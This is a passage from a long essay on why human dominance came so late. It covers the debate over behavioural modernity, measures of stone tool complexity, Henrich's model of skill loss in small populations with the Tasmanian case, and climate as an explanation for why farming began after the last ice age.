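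That argument depends on how many animals there were to begin with. According to Manzano and colleagues, the ecologist Yinon Bar-On and colleagues used Barnosky's baseline in 2018 to calculate that humans had increased the biomass of large land mammals about 4.5-fold. Manzano and colleagues argue that the ice-age figure was closer to 700 million tonnes than to the 200 million they attribute to Barnosky. If so, modern farming has pushed the total only slightly above its natural level, and the return to the old level came later than Barnosky thought. Early humans would also have made up an even smaller share of the total, about 0.03 percent.

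Energy use gives the latest date for human ecological dominance. A person eats about 10 million joules of food a day, so 4 million people used about 0.04 petajoules a day (a petajoule is a million billion joules). Bergman and colleagues' main estimate for all the large wild mammals of the past is 8.9 petajoules a day, more than 200 times as much, and one of their alternative estimates is nearly 100 times higher than that. On the main estimate, the food energy used by humans did not match that used by these mammals until around 1800. Fossil fuels have since added far more to human energy use.

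Human movement, which takes energy, has grown in a similar way. Nature Asia reports that human biomass movement, which combines the weight of moving bodies with the distance they cover, has increased about 40-fold since 1850. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* finds that it is now greater than that of all other land animals combined, although its estimate for wild land animals could be off by a factor of three.

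Counting only food leaves out fire, which may be a serious omission. A few people can burn a large area of grassland. Barnosky cites sediments from parts of Australia and the Americas that record more frequent fires, which people may have set. However, fires can also become more frequent when the animals that ate the vegetation disappear. Nobody has a good estimate of how much energy hunter-gatherers released by burning vegetation.

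### When did dominance begin?

Human dominance did not begin 12,000 years ago by any of these measures. By then, people had spread across six continents and many of the largest animals had disappeared, but the human population was tiny and stayed small for thousands of years. Farming made later growth possible, but the first farmers were not noticeably more dominant than the hunters before them. The second step of the objection is therefore wrong about farming, but roughly right about industry if dominance means biomass or energy use.

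The chimpanzee comparison is about what one species can do to another, so extinctions are more relevant to it than biomass. If dominance began with the extinctions in Australia, around 50,000 years ago, and brains were modern by 160,000 to 135,000 years ago, the delay was about 85,000 to 110,000 years. That is much shorter than 288,000 years, but still very long. For most of that time, people who probably had brains like ours lived in Africa among elephants, lions and buffalo, and there is no clear sign that they affected the land or other animals more than those species did.

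## What changed in human technology during the delay?

Archaeologists have long disagreed about whether human behaviour stayed the same for most of the delay and then advanced suddenly about 50,000 years ago, or developed gradually throughout. The debate is about behavioural modernity, the set of practices, such as art, ornaments and complex tools, that archaeologists have taken as signs of minds like ours. Most of the evidence comes from the Middle Stone Age, a period in Africa that lasted from about 300,000 to 40,000 years ago.

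### Klein's case for a late leap

The archaeologist Richard Klein argued in *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins* (1995) that people acquired fully modern minds only about 50,000 years ago, when a genetic change reorganised the brain without making it bigger. He pointed to a cluster of new behaviours that appeared between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. People began to shape bone, ivory and shell into standard tools, make undisputed art, fish, and carry good stone for scores or even hundreds of kilometres. They moved into the coldest parts of Europe and Asia. Their tools began to vary much more from place to place and to change much faster.

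Klein acknowledged that earlier Africans flaked stone skilfully, lit fires at will, ate large mammals and sometimes buried their dead. But as far as he could tell, they lived much as the Neanderthals did. They made few kinds of tool, almost always from local stone, and those tools hardly varied across vast periods and very different environments.

Klein argues that bodies and behaviour changed slowly together for about two million years, with some early advances in toolmaking coming at around the same time as bigger brains. After 50,000 years ago, bodies stayed much the same while behaviour changed faster and faster. A new ability to innovate would explain this, and Klein suggests it came from a change in the brain that made rapid modern speech possible. Another explanation is that people had long had this ability and some social or technical change led them to use it, but Klein finds this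 circular because it doesn't explain why society or technology changed at that moment.

His theory also explains why the early groups that left Africa died out while the later ones took over the Old World. The dates he had in 1995 fit the spread of a new ability out of Africa. Ostrich eggshell beads appeared in Kenya 46,000 years ago, and similar signs appeared in south-eastern Europe about 43,000 years ago and in western Europe two or three thousand years later. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal*, which traces the later groups' small stone tools back to eastern Africa, concludes that these groups' competitive advantage still needs a compelling explanation.

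Klein admitted that his theory would be very hard to test, since skulls reveal little about how a brain was organised. In 2002 geneticists reported that the human version of FOXP2, a gene related to language, differs from the chimpanzee version, and Stanford Magazine's *Red All Over* presented this as support for Klein. But researchers later found the human variant in Neanderthal DNA too, as American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* recounts. The variant is therefore probably far too old to explain a change 50,000 years ago. A change in another gene could still explain it, but any genetic change that late would have had to spread to populations that had already separated.

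### The African evidence

In *The revolution that wasn't*, McBrearty and Brooks (2000) reply that the leap is an illusion, created by archaeologists who knew Europe much better than Africa. Modern humans arrived in Europe late and brought many of these practices with them, so the change there looks sudden. In Africa, blades, bone tools, pigment, decoration, fishing and long-distance trade appear tens of thousands of years earlier, at sites far apart in space and time. McBrearty and Brooks conclude that people in Africa developed these practices gradually and later carried them elsewhere. Their objection to Klein's date applies, but their complaint about a European bias doesn't entirely, because he also thought modern behaviour began in Africa.

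Some of the best African evidence was already available in 2000, and some has turned up since.

| Find | Place | Years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Stone blades | Kathu Pan, South Africa | about 500,000 |
| Obsidian from 25–50 km away or further, and ground ochre (a red pigment) | Olorgesailie, Kenya | about 300,000 |
| Barbed bone points, with signs of fishing | Katanda, Democratic Republic of Congo | 155,000–90,000 |
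| Pigment mixtures and pierced shells | several sites | about 100,000 |
| Pierced seashells, well inland | Taforalt, Morocco | about 82,000 |
| Geometric engravings | Blombos Cave, South Africa | about 80,000 |
| Heat-treated stone | Pinnacle Point, South Africa | 72,000 or earlier |

Klein suspected that many supposedly early art objects had slipped down from younger layers or bore natural marks that looked deliberate. He said he would accept only fairly large numbers of highly patterned objects from well-documented contexts. Even in 1995 he regarded the Katanda points as perhaps the most serious obstacle to his theory, although he wondered why larger African collections of apparently the same age had no bone points or fish. The pierced shells and Blombos engravings seem to meet his standard, because the shells come from several sites and often carry traces of pigment, and Blombos has produced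 a number of engraved plaques. Ornaments and engraving therefore began well before 50,000 years ago.

A supporter of Klein could date the genetic change earlier. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* describes long periods without change until about 100,000 years ago, when people began adding one innovation to another. *The mystery of language evolution* also finds only occasional refinements in early technology, with no sign of continual improvement until very recently. An earlier date fits the shells and engravings better, although 100,000 years ago is still later than the likely date of the deepest split among living people.

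Some items on the list are also poor evidence of a modern mind. The Kathu Pan blades are about 200,000 years older than the oldest *Homo sapiens* fossils. The Conversation's *The revolution that wasn't* describes obsidian at Olorgesailie from around the time the species first appears, when braincases were still long and low. Klein himself discusses a cave at Arcy-sur-Cure in France where Neanderthals apparently made bone tools and pendants and built huts. He was tempted to think they had copied their new neighbours, but he couldn't explain why, if they could copy, they hadn't copied much more. If Neanderthals could adopt these practices, the practices can't show when our own brains changed.

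### Gains that did not last

Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African record region by region. Like McBrearty and Brooks, they found no sudden leap, but they also rejected a steady build-up across the continent. Innovations appeared at different times in different regions, and some lasted longer than others. Long periods of little change separated them, during which people don't seem to have built on earlier advances. Scerri and Will found no date by which the whole set of "modern" innovations was in place.

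Between about 65,000 and 60,000 years ago, people in southern Africa made many small blades with one edge deliberately blunted, probably so that they could fix them into handles. These tools then became rare for tens of thousands of years before similar ones became common again.

A genetic improvement does not easily explain why the new tools disappeared. If better brains had produced them, the tools should have stayed, since the toolmakers' descendants presumably inherited those brains. Scerri and Will think people had similar mental abilities throughout and expressed them differently according to circumstances, above all how many people there were and how well their groups were connected. The disappearances are probably the best evidence against Klein's view, but Africa is huge and has few excavated sites, so some of the gaps may only reflect where archaeologists have dug. People can also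 abandon a tool they still know how to make because they no longer need it.

Much simpler skills seem to have been less likely to be lost. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined the dates of African sites with Oldowan tools, a very early and simple kind of flaked stone, and found no gap long enough to suggest that people had ever lost the knowledge of how to make stone tools. In modern experiments, people with no training can work out basic flaking for themselves, so a group that forgot it could probably have reinvented it. A technique with many more steps would be much harder to recover.

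Technology changed unevenly even around the time of Klein's leap. In *Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity at the Middle-Upper Paleolithic transition*, Kadowaki, Wakano and colleagues (2024) measured the amount of cutting edge that toolmakers in southern Jordan got from a given quantity of stone. This amount increased only after the new toolkits had begun to appear, when people started making very small blades.

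### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Beads, blades and fishing are hard to compare. Stone tools are easier to compare because they survive from every period and people have always used them for much the same jobs of cutting, scraping and piercing. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, therefore measured how complicated stone tools were to make.

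In *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, Paige and Perreault (2023) count the distinct steps used to make stone tools. They list 33 possible steps, such as heating the stone, resting it on an anvil, hitting it with a soft hammer or pressing flakes off instead of striking them. They read published descriptions of tools and used a written set of rules to decide which steps each toolmaker had used. The main data cover 62 separate toolmaking sequences. A step counts once however often the maker repeats it, so a high count means that the maker combined many techniques, not necessarily that the work took a long time.

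Judging which tools required inherited knowledge means knowing how complicated a tool could be without it. Three comparisons gave a range of one to six steps: the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, tools made in experiments by people with no previous experience, and the results of removing flakes at random.

Tools made from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago took two to four steps, no more than this baseline. From then until about 600,000 years ago, they took four to seven, which barely exceeds it. After that, the range widened to between 5 and 18, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* mentions a blade from Finland, about 10,000 years old, that took 19. Paige and Perreault infer that people relied on cumulative culture by about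 600,000 years ago, some 300,000 years before the oldest *Homo sapiens* fossils and possibly before our ancestors split from those of the Neanderthals. Neanderthal tools took 9 to 13 steps, and some were more complex than the blades modern humans made at the time.

The increase after 600,000 years ago was faster than before, but still too slow for a generation of toolmakers to notice. The highest step count had risen from 4 to 7 over the previous 1.2 million years, or one extra step every 400,000 years. It then rose from 7 to 18 or 19 over the next 600,000 years, or about one extra step every 50,000 years.

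The date of 600,000 years ago is less certain than the long-term rise. The data include no sites from West Africa or South America and cover little of Asia. Rare techniques are more likely to turn up in large collections, but the data don't record how large each collection was. There are also far more young sites than old ones, and a larger sample tends to have a higher top score even if the technology hasn't changed. In *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, an earlier analysis of 1,197 collections, Paige (2022) concluded that people were relying on cumulative culture by about 2 million years ago, but was much less sure when the growth in complexity sped up.

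Other evidence also suggests an early start. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates the first cumulative culture to between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, partly because experiments show that it is hard to learn to make the stone tools of that period alone or just by watching. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* compares how deeply toolmakers nest one series of actions inside another. Making handaxes and related tools, which began around 1.8 million years ago, involved deeper nesting than making Oldowan tools or chimpanzee tool use. All these studies place the beginnings of complex toolmaking before or around the origin of our species, and their findings can be explained without a new kind of mind appearing 50,000 years ago.

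### Skills that leave no trace

Stone tools were probably only a small part of what early people made. *Searching for the earliest archaeological record* notes that living primates make the vast majority of their tools from wood, leaves and grasses, which rarely survive. At Kalambo Falls in Zambia, waterlogged ground preserved two interlocking logs that people had shaped about 476,000 years ago. Stone tools alone would not have shown that people were building with timber so early. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution, told Scientific American that ropes and nets might be more than 600,000 years old and that we would have no way of knowing.

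Knowledge that people carried in their heads is even harder to find. Sterelny (2023) notes in *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise* that foragers can typically recognise hundreds of plant species, and sometimes thousands. Good trackers can read broken, overlapping footprints in combinations they have never seen. Nobody could discover all the facts about these plants in a lifetime, though an observant person could discover any one of them. Sterelny argues that people depended on such expertise throughout the last 100,000 years of the ice ages, and probably earlier. This is plausible, though the argument relies heavily on what is known about recent foragers, who may know more than people did 100,000 years ago.

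Recent foragers also show that an absence of art can be misleading. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* examines nearly complete records of the belongings of three African foraging peoples. It finds that many groups with fully modern minds would leave very little that an archaeologist could identify as modern, so someone using Klein's method could mistake them for people with simpler minds.

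Older objects are more likely to have rotted, so the record exaggerates how fast technology improved and probably understates early skill, though by an unknown amount. Poor preservation can't explain all of the apparent improvement, because stone survives well, and one of Klein's main points was that stone tools varied little before 50,000 years ago.

### New minds or lost knowledge?

If Klein were right, the delay would almost disappear by some measures, because people would have acquired modern minds around when they reached Australia and its largest animals began to die out. That would fit steep returns to intelligence, as would a late change in brain shape.

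The evidence better supports a patchy build-up, which still leaves a long delay. On this view, people had capable minds by 160,000 to 135,000 years ago but often failed to keep what they learned. They could invent beads, bone points and new kinds of blade, but their descendants could then go without them for thousands of years. This repeated loss of knowledge would have limited what people could achieve, which would explain the delay.

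The stone tools also raise a difficulty for Vinding's view that cumulative culture made humans powerful. If cumulative culture began 600,000 years ago, it preceded the extinctions in Australia by about 550,000 years, several times longer than the delay after brains became modern. In that case, cumulative culture alone can't have been enough to make humans dominant quickly, just as a large brain wasn't. Vinding could reply that human power depended on how much knowledge had accumulated, and that early humans accumulated it extremely slowly.

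## Why did knowledge build up so slowly?

Small, isolated groups can lose skills they still need. The first settlers of the Torres Islands, in the far north of Vanuatu, must have arrived in seaworthy canoes. But when the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers worked there in the early twentieth century, the islanders had only bamboo catamarans, which were useless for fishing and too flimsy for travel beyond the local islands, even though raw materials were not in short supply. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) cites this case and proposes a general explanation for such losses. If ice-age groups in Africa lost skills in the same way, that would help explain why new tools and ornaments kept appearing there and then disappearing.

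### How copying loses skill

Suppose everyone in a group learns to make nets by copying the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most learners end up worse than the person they copy, because watching someone work doesn't reveal everything that person knows. A few do better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The group's nets improve only if its best net-maker is far enough above average to make up for the losses in copying.

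Henrich's model uses three quantities:

- N is the number of people who learn the skill and whom others can copy.
- α (alpha) is the loss in copying, meaning how far a typical learner falls short of the person copied.
- β (beta) is the spread of learners' results.

Henrich assumes that these results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of unusually good outcomes. The calculation then has three steps:

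1. In a group of N people, the best person is on average β × ln N above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm.
2. Everyone in the next generation copies that person. The most common result is α below the best person's skill, but the long tail raises the average by 0.577β. The average learner therefore falls short by α − 0.577β.
3. Subtracting this shortfall from the best person's lead gives the change in the group's average skill per generation:

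change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

If α is eight times β, the average learner falls short of the best person by about 7.4β. In a group of 1,000 learners, the best person is only 6.9β above average, so average skill falls by about 0.5β every generation. In a group of 4,000, the best person is 8.3β above average, and average skill rises by about 0.9β. The two effects balance when the natural log of the group size is about 7.4, so average skill grows only in groups of more than about 1,700 learners.

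With these values, only about one learner in 3,000 becomes more skilled than the person they copied. A group of 1,000 produces such a learner roughly once every three generations. In the other generations, even the best learner is worse than the best of the generation before.

Skills that are harder to copy need many more learners:

| α divided by β | Learners needed for skill to grow |
|---|---|
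| 5 | about 80 |
| 6 | about 230 |
| 7 | about 620 |
| 8 | about 1,700 |
| 9 | about 4,600 |
| 10 | about 12,400 |

If a group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, a skill in the fourth row starts to decay, while one in the third row keeps improving, but more slowly. The decay continues until people are left with a simpler technique they can pass on reliably.

Above the threshold, extra people make little difference. In the worked example, raising N a thousandfold, from 4,000 to 4 million, makes skill grow only about nine times faster. The model is therefore better at explaining why small groups lose skills than why large ones advance quickly. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) point out in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* that larger populations also have more inventors and are less likely to lose a skill by chance. Some models of long-run growth assume that more people have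 more ideas.

### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain the technology of Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge, leaving a strait about 200 kilometres wide. When Europeans arrived, according to Henrich, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. People across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs and several sorts of net.

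Knowledge seems to have built up slowly partly because people lost skills they already had. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers from 7,000 years ago, and 15 in layers from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones had disappeared from Tasmanian sites by 3,800 years ago, and early European visitors reported that the Tasmanians found the idea of eating fish disgusting. Stone tools, meanwhile, slowly improved, as the model predicts for skills that are easier to copy.

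About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania at European contact. Henrich leaves out children, older people and whichever sex didn't practise a given craft, and estimates that N was between 800 and 1,000. That is below the threshold in the worked example, but nobody has measured α or β for any Tasmanian skill, so the real threshold could have been higher or lower.

Some researchers think the Tasmanians gave up these things because they no longer needed them. Henrich replies by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived in a similarly cold, wet place and hunted similar animals. The Fuegians had bows, nets, bone tools and sewn clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger populations to the north. The Tiwi, who lived on two tropical islands off northern Australia and had little contact with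 the mainland, tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 foraging peoples.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account. They say that bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving up bone points, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and shell necklaces, which were probably harder to learn. Vaesen and colleagues describe Tasmanian boats as seaworthy canoes, while Henrich calls them crude rafts. The fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered, but Henrich answers that seal bones continue in later layers while fish bones don't.

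Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tool than people on the mainland, but they didn't necessarily lose the missing ones. Henrich himself writes that they had lost or never developed many of them. The timing also fits his model a little awkwardly, because bone tools outlasted the land bridge by at least 6,000 years. The Tasmanian record is consistent with the model, but too uncertain to be good evidence for it.

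### Density and contact between groups

During the delay, most people lived in small groups with neighbours, not on isolated islands. In *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (2009), Powell, Shennan and Thomas adapted Henrich's model to these conditions. They simulated 100 groups scattered across a landscape, with some people moving between them. Children learned first from a parent and could then copy someone else, usually a more skilled person. The researchers ran each simulation for 100 generations and averaged the results of 100 runs.

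Once there were more than about 50 groups, adding more made little difference to skill, which depended instead on how densely the groups were packed and how far people moved. When one half of the simulated world was ten times as dense as the other, skill built up further there, even though people could cross between the halves. Giving people in one half a longer migration range had the same effect. So N in Henrich's formula should count everyone whose work a learner has a chance to copy. That could be many more people than live in one camp, but far fewer than on the whole continent.

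Contact between groups could protect skills even where people were thinly spread. In simulations of the last 120,000 years, *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* found that groups could keep useful traits through periods of poor climate if they adopted traits from distant groups at least as fast as they lost them.

Powell and colleagues also compared their model with the archaeological record, in which signs of modern behaviour came and went in southern Africa from about 90,000 years ago but spread quickly in Europe about 45,000 years ago. Using population estimates from DNA, they found that Europe was then about as densely populated as sub-Saharan Africa had been when modern behaviour first appeared there. They conclude that population can explain the timing without any improvement in the brain.

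Vaesen and colleagues cite newer DNA estimates that give the opposite result, with the African population shrinking when the new practices appeared and the European one at a historic low. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, the reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), points to a problem with all such estimates. Groups that rarely mix keep more genetic diversity between them, so their DNA can look like that of a larger population even though they have fewer people to learn from. A rise in the genetic estimate could therefore mean either more people to copy or less contact between groups.

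Powell and colleagues tried to avoid this by trusting the estimates only for regions with evidence of mixing. That helps, but the match between Europe and Africa is still weak evidence.

### Do larger groups have better technology?

Vaesen and colleagues also criticise the models' assumptions. If learners copy only their parents, or whatever most people do, a larger population no longer produces more skill. They argue that people in small-scale societies do learn mainly from their parents. They add that a group can make up for losing its most gifted members by practising more.

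Henrich and colleagues reply that people often learn from their parents first and from experts later. The Aka, foragers in Central Africa, say they learned most skills from a parent of the same sex. But Aka boys also learn to hunt from great elephant hunters and to heal from respected shamans. The Aka also adopted the crossbow recently, so its first users can't have learned it from their parents. This seems a good answer, because the models only require that some learners seek out skilled people. The result also doesn't depend on the Gumbel curve. According to Henrich and colleagues, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen 2012) found that population size still mattered with an ordinary bell curve, although somewhat less.

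Comparisons between living or recent societies are harder for Henrich's side to explain. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible influence on technology. Only two linked larger populations to more complex technology, one using 10 Pacific island groups and the other 45 food-producing societies. Four of the other six found an effect only from environmental risk, such as the danger of running short of food. Critics have also pointed to small populations that kept highly complex technologies, as *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes.

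The evidence from farmers and herders fits Henrich's argument better. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) studied 40 such groups and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones. Mark Collard also co-wrote the 2016 critique. But everyone alive during the delay was a forager, so the results for foragers matter more here.

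Henrich and colleagues object that three of the six negative studies used the same or similar data, and that another contained no real test. They also say that group size is the wrong measure, because foragers learn from people in other groups. This second objection is consistent with the theory, which was always about the number of people sharing knowledge. But it makes the theory hard to refute, since anyone can explain a small group with complex tools by saying it must have had many contacts. A fair test would measure those contacts first and then use them to predict how complex the group's tools are.

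### Laboratory tests

Laboratory experiments let researchers control contact between people. *Bigger groups make better tools*, from Science News Explores, describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a short video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew one in a computer game, which scored it by how much food it would catch. After each of the 15 rounds, students saw their teammates' designs and scores and could change their own designs.

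Most students began with tools worse than the ones in the video. By the end, those in groups of 8 or 16 had matched or beaten the video's designs. The two sizes did about equally well, so the benefit of extra people may level off. Henrich, who wasn't involved in the experiment, told Science News that "it's better to be social than smart." He and his colleagues add that small groups were much more likely to give up the complicated, high-scoring tool for the simple one and never recover it.

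An experiment in which students drew nets is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and its result is disputed. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment with paper planes, in which participants could learn from one, two or four earlier makers. Only those who learned from one maker improved over the generations, and they did no better than people working alone. Those with more makers to learn from had better planes to copy, but may have had too much to remember.

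A study outside the laboratory gives Henrich's model some support. Henrich and colleagues describe work by Bell (2015) on women in Tonga learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. The women's results followed a Gumbel curve, and Bell's estimates of α and β suggested that the skill could decline if the teachers weren't good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact and had to start reconstructing it from a tattered museum specimen.

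The experiments show that contact with more people can help but doesn't always. They can't show what happens to hundreds of learners over thousands of years.

### Did early societies suppress new ideas?

The physicist David Deutsch attributes the slow progress to social pressure. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that early people were creative but used their creativity to copy customs exactly. Copying takes creativity because a learner can't see the idea behind another person's behaviour and has to guess it. In what Deutsch calls static societies, people gained status by following custom faithfully and were punished for departing from it. Creativity could therefore be useful for a very long time while producing almost nothing new.

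The claim that copying takes creativity is plausible. Sterelny points out that nobody can learn to track animals by imitating a tracker's movements, because most of the skill is working out what the tracks mean. The claim about punishment is harder to establish, since people can have good reasons to follow custom exactly. Making manioc, a starchy root, safe to eat takes several days of scraping, grating, washing and waiting to remove compounds that release cyanide. People can do this without knowing why it works, and someone who skipped a step that seemed pointless could poison their family.

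The neuroscientist Erik Hoel offers a different, speculative explanation in his 2022 essay *The Gossip Trap*. In groups where everybody knows everybody, which he takes to mean up to about 150 people, reputation governs everything. People use gossip to pull down anyone who stands out, so nobody can build the lasting authority needed to organise large projects. On this view, civilisation began when groups grew too large to be controlled by gossip and people had to create formal institutions.

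Records of foragers rejecting useful techniques or punishing inventors would support these ideas, and there are a few hints of such behaviour. If Tasmanians did once fish, their later disgust at fish could have stopped anyone from taking up fishing again. The anthropologist Richard Lee reported that the !Kung of the Kalahari belittle a hunter's large kill, but they do this to keep him from becoming arrogant, not to discourage better hunting.

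Other foragers readily adopt new methods. Henrich and colleagues describe how the Penan of Borneo learned from other groups to lure pigs and deer by imitating macaque calls. When snowmobiles put too much strain on traditional sledges in Siberia, a Khanty innovator borrowed features from Russian horse-drawn sledges, and the new design spread. These examples count against the idea that foragers always resist novelty. But they are recent, and people 100,000 years ago may have been less open to change.

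The archaeological record is a better test of Deutsch's claim. If people had copied customs exactly, their traditions should have lasted, with few inventions and few losses. The small blunted blades of southern Africa don't fit this, because they appeared and disappeared. Deutsch also counts nearly every civilisation before the Enlightenment as static, so his theory can't explain why farming began when it did.

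Hoel's idea predicts a change when single communities outgrew about 150 people, whereas the population models predict one when more groups came into contact, even if each group stayed small. Archaeologists could in principle test the two explanations by comparing the size of settlements with how far materials and styles travelled between them.

Suppression of inventions would also have had to last for around 100,000 years in many separate groups. A group that tolerated useful inventions should have had an advantage over its neighbours, so it is hard to see why no such group emerged and spread.

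Social pressure could still have made the population problem worse. In Henrich's formula, punishing unusual results would reduce β. If β halves in the worked example and α stays the same, the threshold rises from about 1,700 learners to about 5 million, more than the estimated world population when farming began. Strict copying would presumably reduce α too, and if both halved, the threshold wouldn't change. Suppression therefore does the most damage when it prevents improvements but not mistakes.

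### Individual ability and group knowledge

Step 3 of the objection is that humans long had intelligence without dominance. If the population models are even roughly right, individuals may have been as clever as we are, but their groups could not keep what they discovered. Someone could have invented a better trap and someone else could have reinvented it ten generations later, without either trap lasting long enough for archaeologists to find it. The slow growth of technology would then be poor evidence about how inventive individuals were.

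Intelligence still matters. Henrich assumes that everyone has the same mental abilities, but α partly depends on how well people learn. If better learners reduced α from eight times β to seven, the population needed to maintain the skill would fall from about 1,700 to about 620. A population of 1,000 would then improve the skill instead of losing it.

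## Why did farming begin only after the last ice age?

The repeated loss of skills in small groups could explain why technology improved so slowly, but not why farming began in several unconnected places within a few thousand years. Something must have changed for people in Asia, Africa and the Americas at around the same time, and the obvious candidate is the climate. The Pleistocene, the epoch of repeated ice ages, ended about 11,700 years ago, and the warmer, steadier Holocene has lasted ever since.

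In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argue that nobody could have developed farming during the last ice age, but that most people were bound to take it up eventually in the Holocene.

### How the ice age could have prevented farming

Air bubbles in Antarctic ice show that the atmosphere contained about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide during the last ice age and about 250 at the start of the Holocene. Plants need carbon dioxide to grow, and when it is scarce they also lose more water through the pores that take it in. Much of the ice-age world was already dry. Cunniff (2016) describes an experiment in which the wild ancestor of one cereal nearly doubled in weight when carbon dioxide rose by half, from an ice-age level to a later one. Cunniff, Jones and Charles (2017), in *Yield responses of wild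 C3 and C4 crop progenitors to sub-ambient CO2*, found that wild wheat, barley and millets also produced less grain at the ice-age level.

Poor harvests would have made farming less rewarding, but not necessarily impossible. Richerson and colleagues suspect the unstable climate mattered more, although they admit they can't separate its effects from those of drought and low carbon dioxide.

Temperatures in Greenland swung by up to 16°C during the last ice age, and the warmings took only decades, according to *Temperature variations in Greenland from 10 to 110 kyr b2k*, by Kindler, Leuenberger and colleagues (2013). Nobody would have farmed in Greenland then, but Richerson and colleagues also cite large swings in milder places. Off the coast of California, sea temperatures varied by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Pollen from a lake in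 southern Italy shows that the surrounding woodland changed greatly within about a century.

Changes in the ice age climate from one year or decade to the next would have ruined harvests. Richerson and colleagues suggest that floods and droughts of a kind that now happen once a century might have happened once a decade. Stored grain can feed a village through the winter, but seldom through several bad years. Foragers can switch to whichever plants are doing well, while farmers depend on a few crops.

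Climate changes over centuries could also have interrupted the shift to farming. To become farmers, people had to work out a healthy diet based on plants, make new tools and reorganise their whole year, which took thousands of years even in the fastest known case. During the ice age, the local plants could have changed before they finished.

The end of the ice age provides a partial test of whether an unstable climate or a shortage of carbon dioxide delayed farming. The climate became warmer and steadier about 14,500 years ago, and the Natufians, a people of the eastern Mediterranean, settled in villages and gathered wild wheat and barley. When severe cold returned about 12,900 years ago, they became nomadic again. Farming began in the region only after the cold ended, about 11,600 years ago. The unstable climate could explain why the Natufians left their villages, but a shortage of carbon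 dioxide can't, because carbon dioxide kept rising throughout the cold spell.

Some archaeologists think the hardship of the cold spell instead pushed the Natufians to start planting. Richerson and colleagues answer that about 15 similar swings earlier in the ice age did not lead to farming anywhere. This is reasonable, but the people who lived through those earlier swings may not have had the Natufians' experience of village life and wild cereals.

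The case for a link between climate and farming is weaker in Japan. Archaeology's *How Did Climate Impact the Origins of Farming?* (2021) reports that researchers studying mud from Lake Suigetsu think people there began domesticating plants as the climate steadied about 14,000 years ago, but Richerson and colleagues date the first clearly domesticated plants in Japan to roughly the last 3,000 years.

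The tropics are a problem for the claim that farming was impossible everywhere during the last ice age. In *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, the economist Andrea Matranga (2024) objects that people lived near the equator without farming for tens of thousands of years, in climates much like those that followed the ice age. But Richerson and colleagues point to evidence that tropical rainfall varied greatly, and low carbon dioxide affected plants everywhere. Even so, the evidence better supports the view that farming was very difficult in most places than the view that it was impossible everywhere.

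### Separate beginnings

Matranga counts at least seven independent origins of farming, all between about 12,000 and 5,000 years ago. They were in western Asia, north China, south China, sub-Saharan Africa, the Andes, Mexico and eastern North America. Richerson and colleagues add highland New Guinea and Amazonia as less certain cases. Each of the well-understood centres began with its own crops and had no farming neighbours to copy. People in eastern North America grew sunflowers, squash and goosefoot for about 4,000 years before maize arrived from Mexico.

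A rough way to check whether this was coincidence is to assume that farming in each region was equally likely to begin at any time in the last 60,000 years. The chance that all seven beginnings would fall in the last 12,000 years is then about one in 78,000. This overstates the evidence against coincidence, because there were probably no people in the Americas for much of that time. For the four Asian and African cases alone, the chance is about one in 600.

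So there was probably a common cause, but it need not have been climate. Knowledge might instead have grown slowly everywhere until people in several places were ready to farm. Richerson and colleagues reply that people in western Asia went from unspecialised hunting and gathering to farming villages in about 4,000 years, while people with similar abilities had made little progress towards farming in the previous 30,000.

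Another possible common cause is that growing populations ran short of wild food. Richerson and colleagues show that this should have happened much sooner, using a standard equation for population growth:

growth rate per person = r(1 − N/K)

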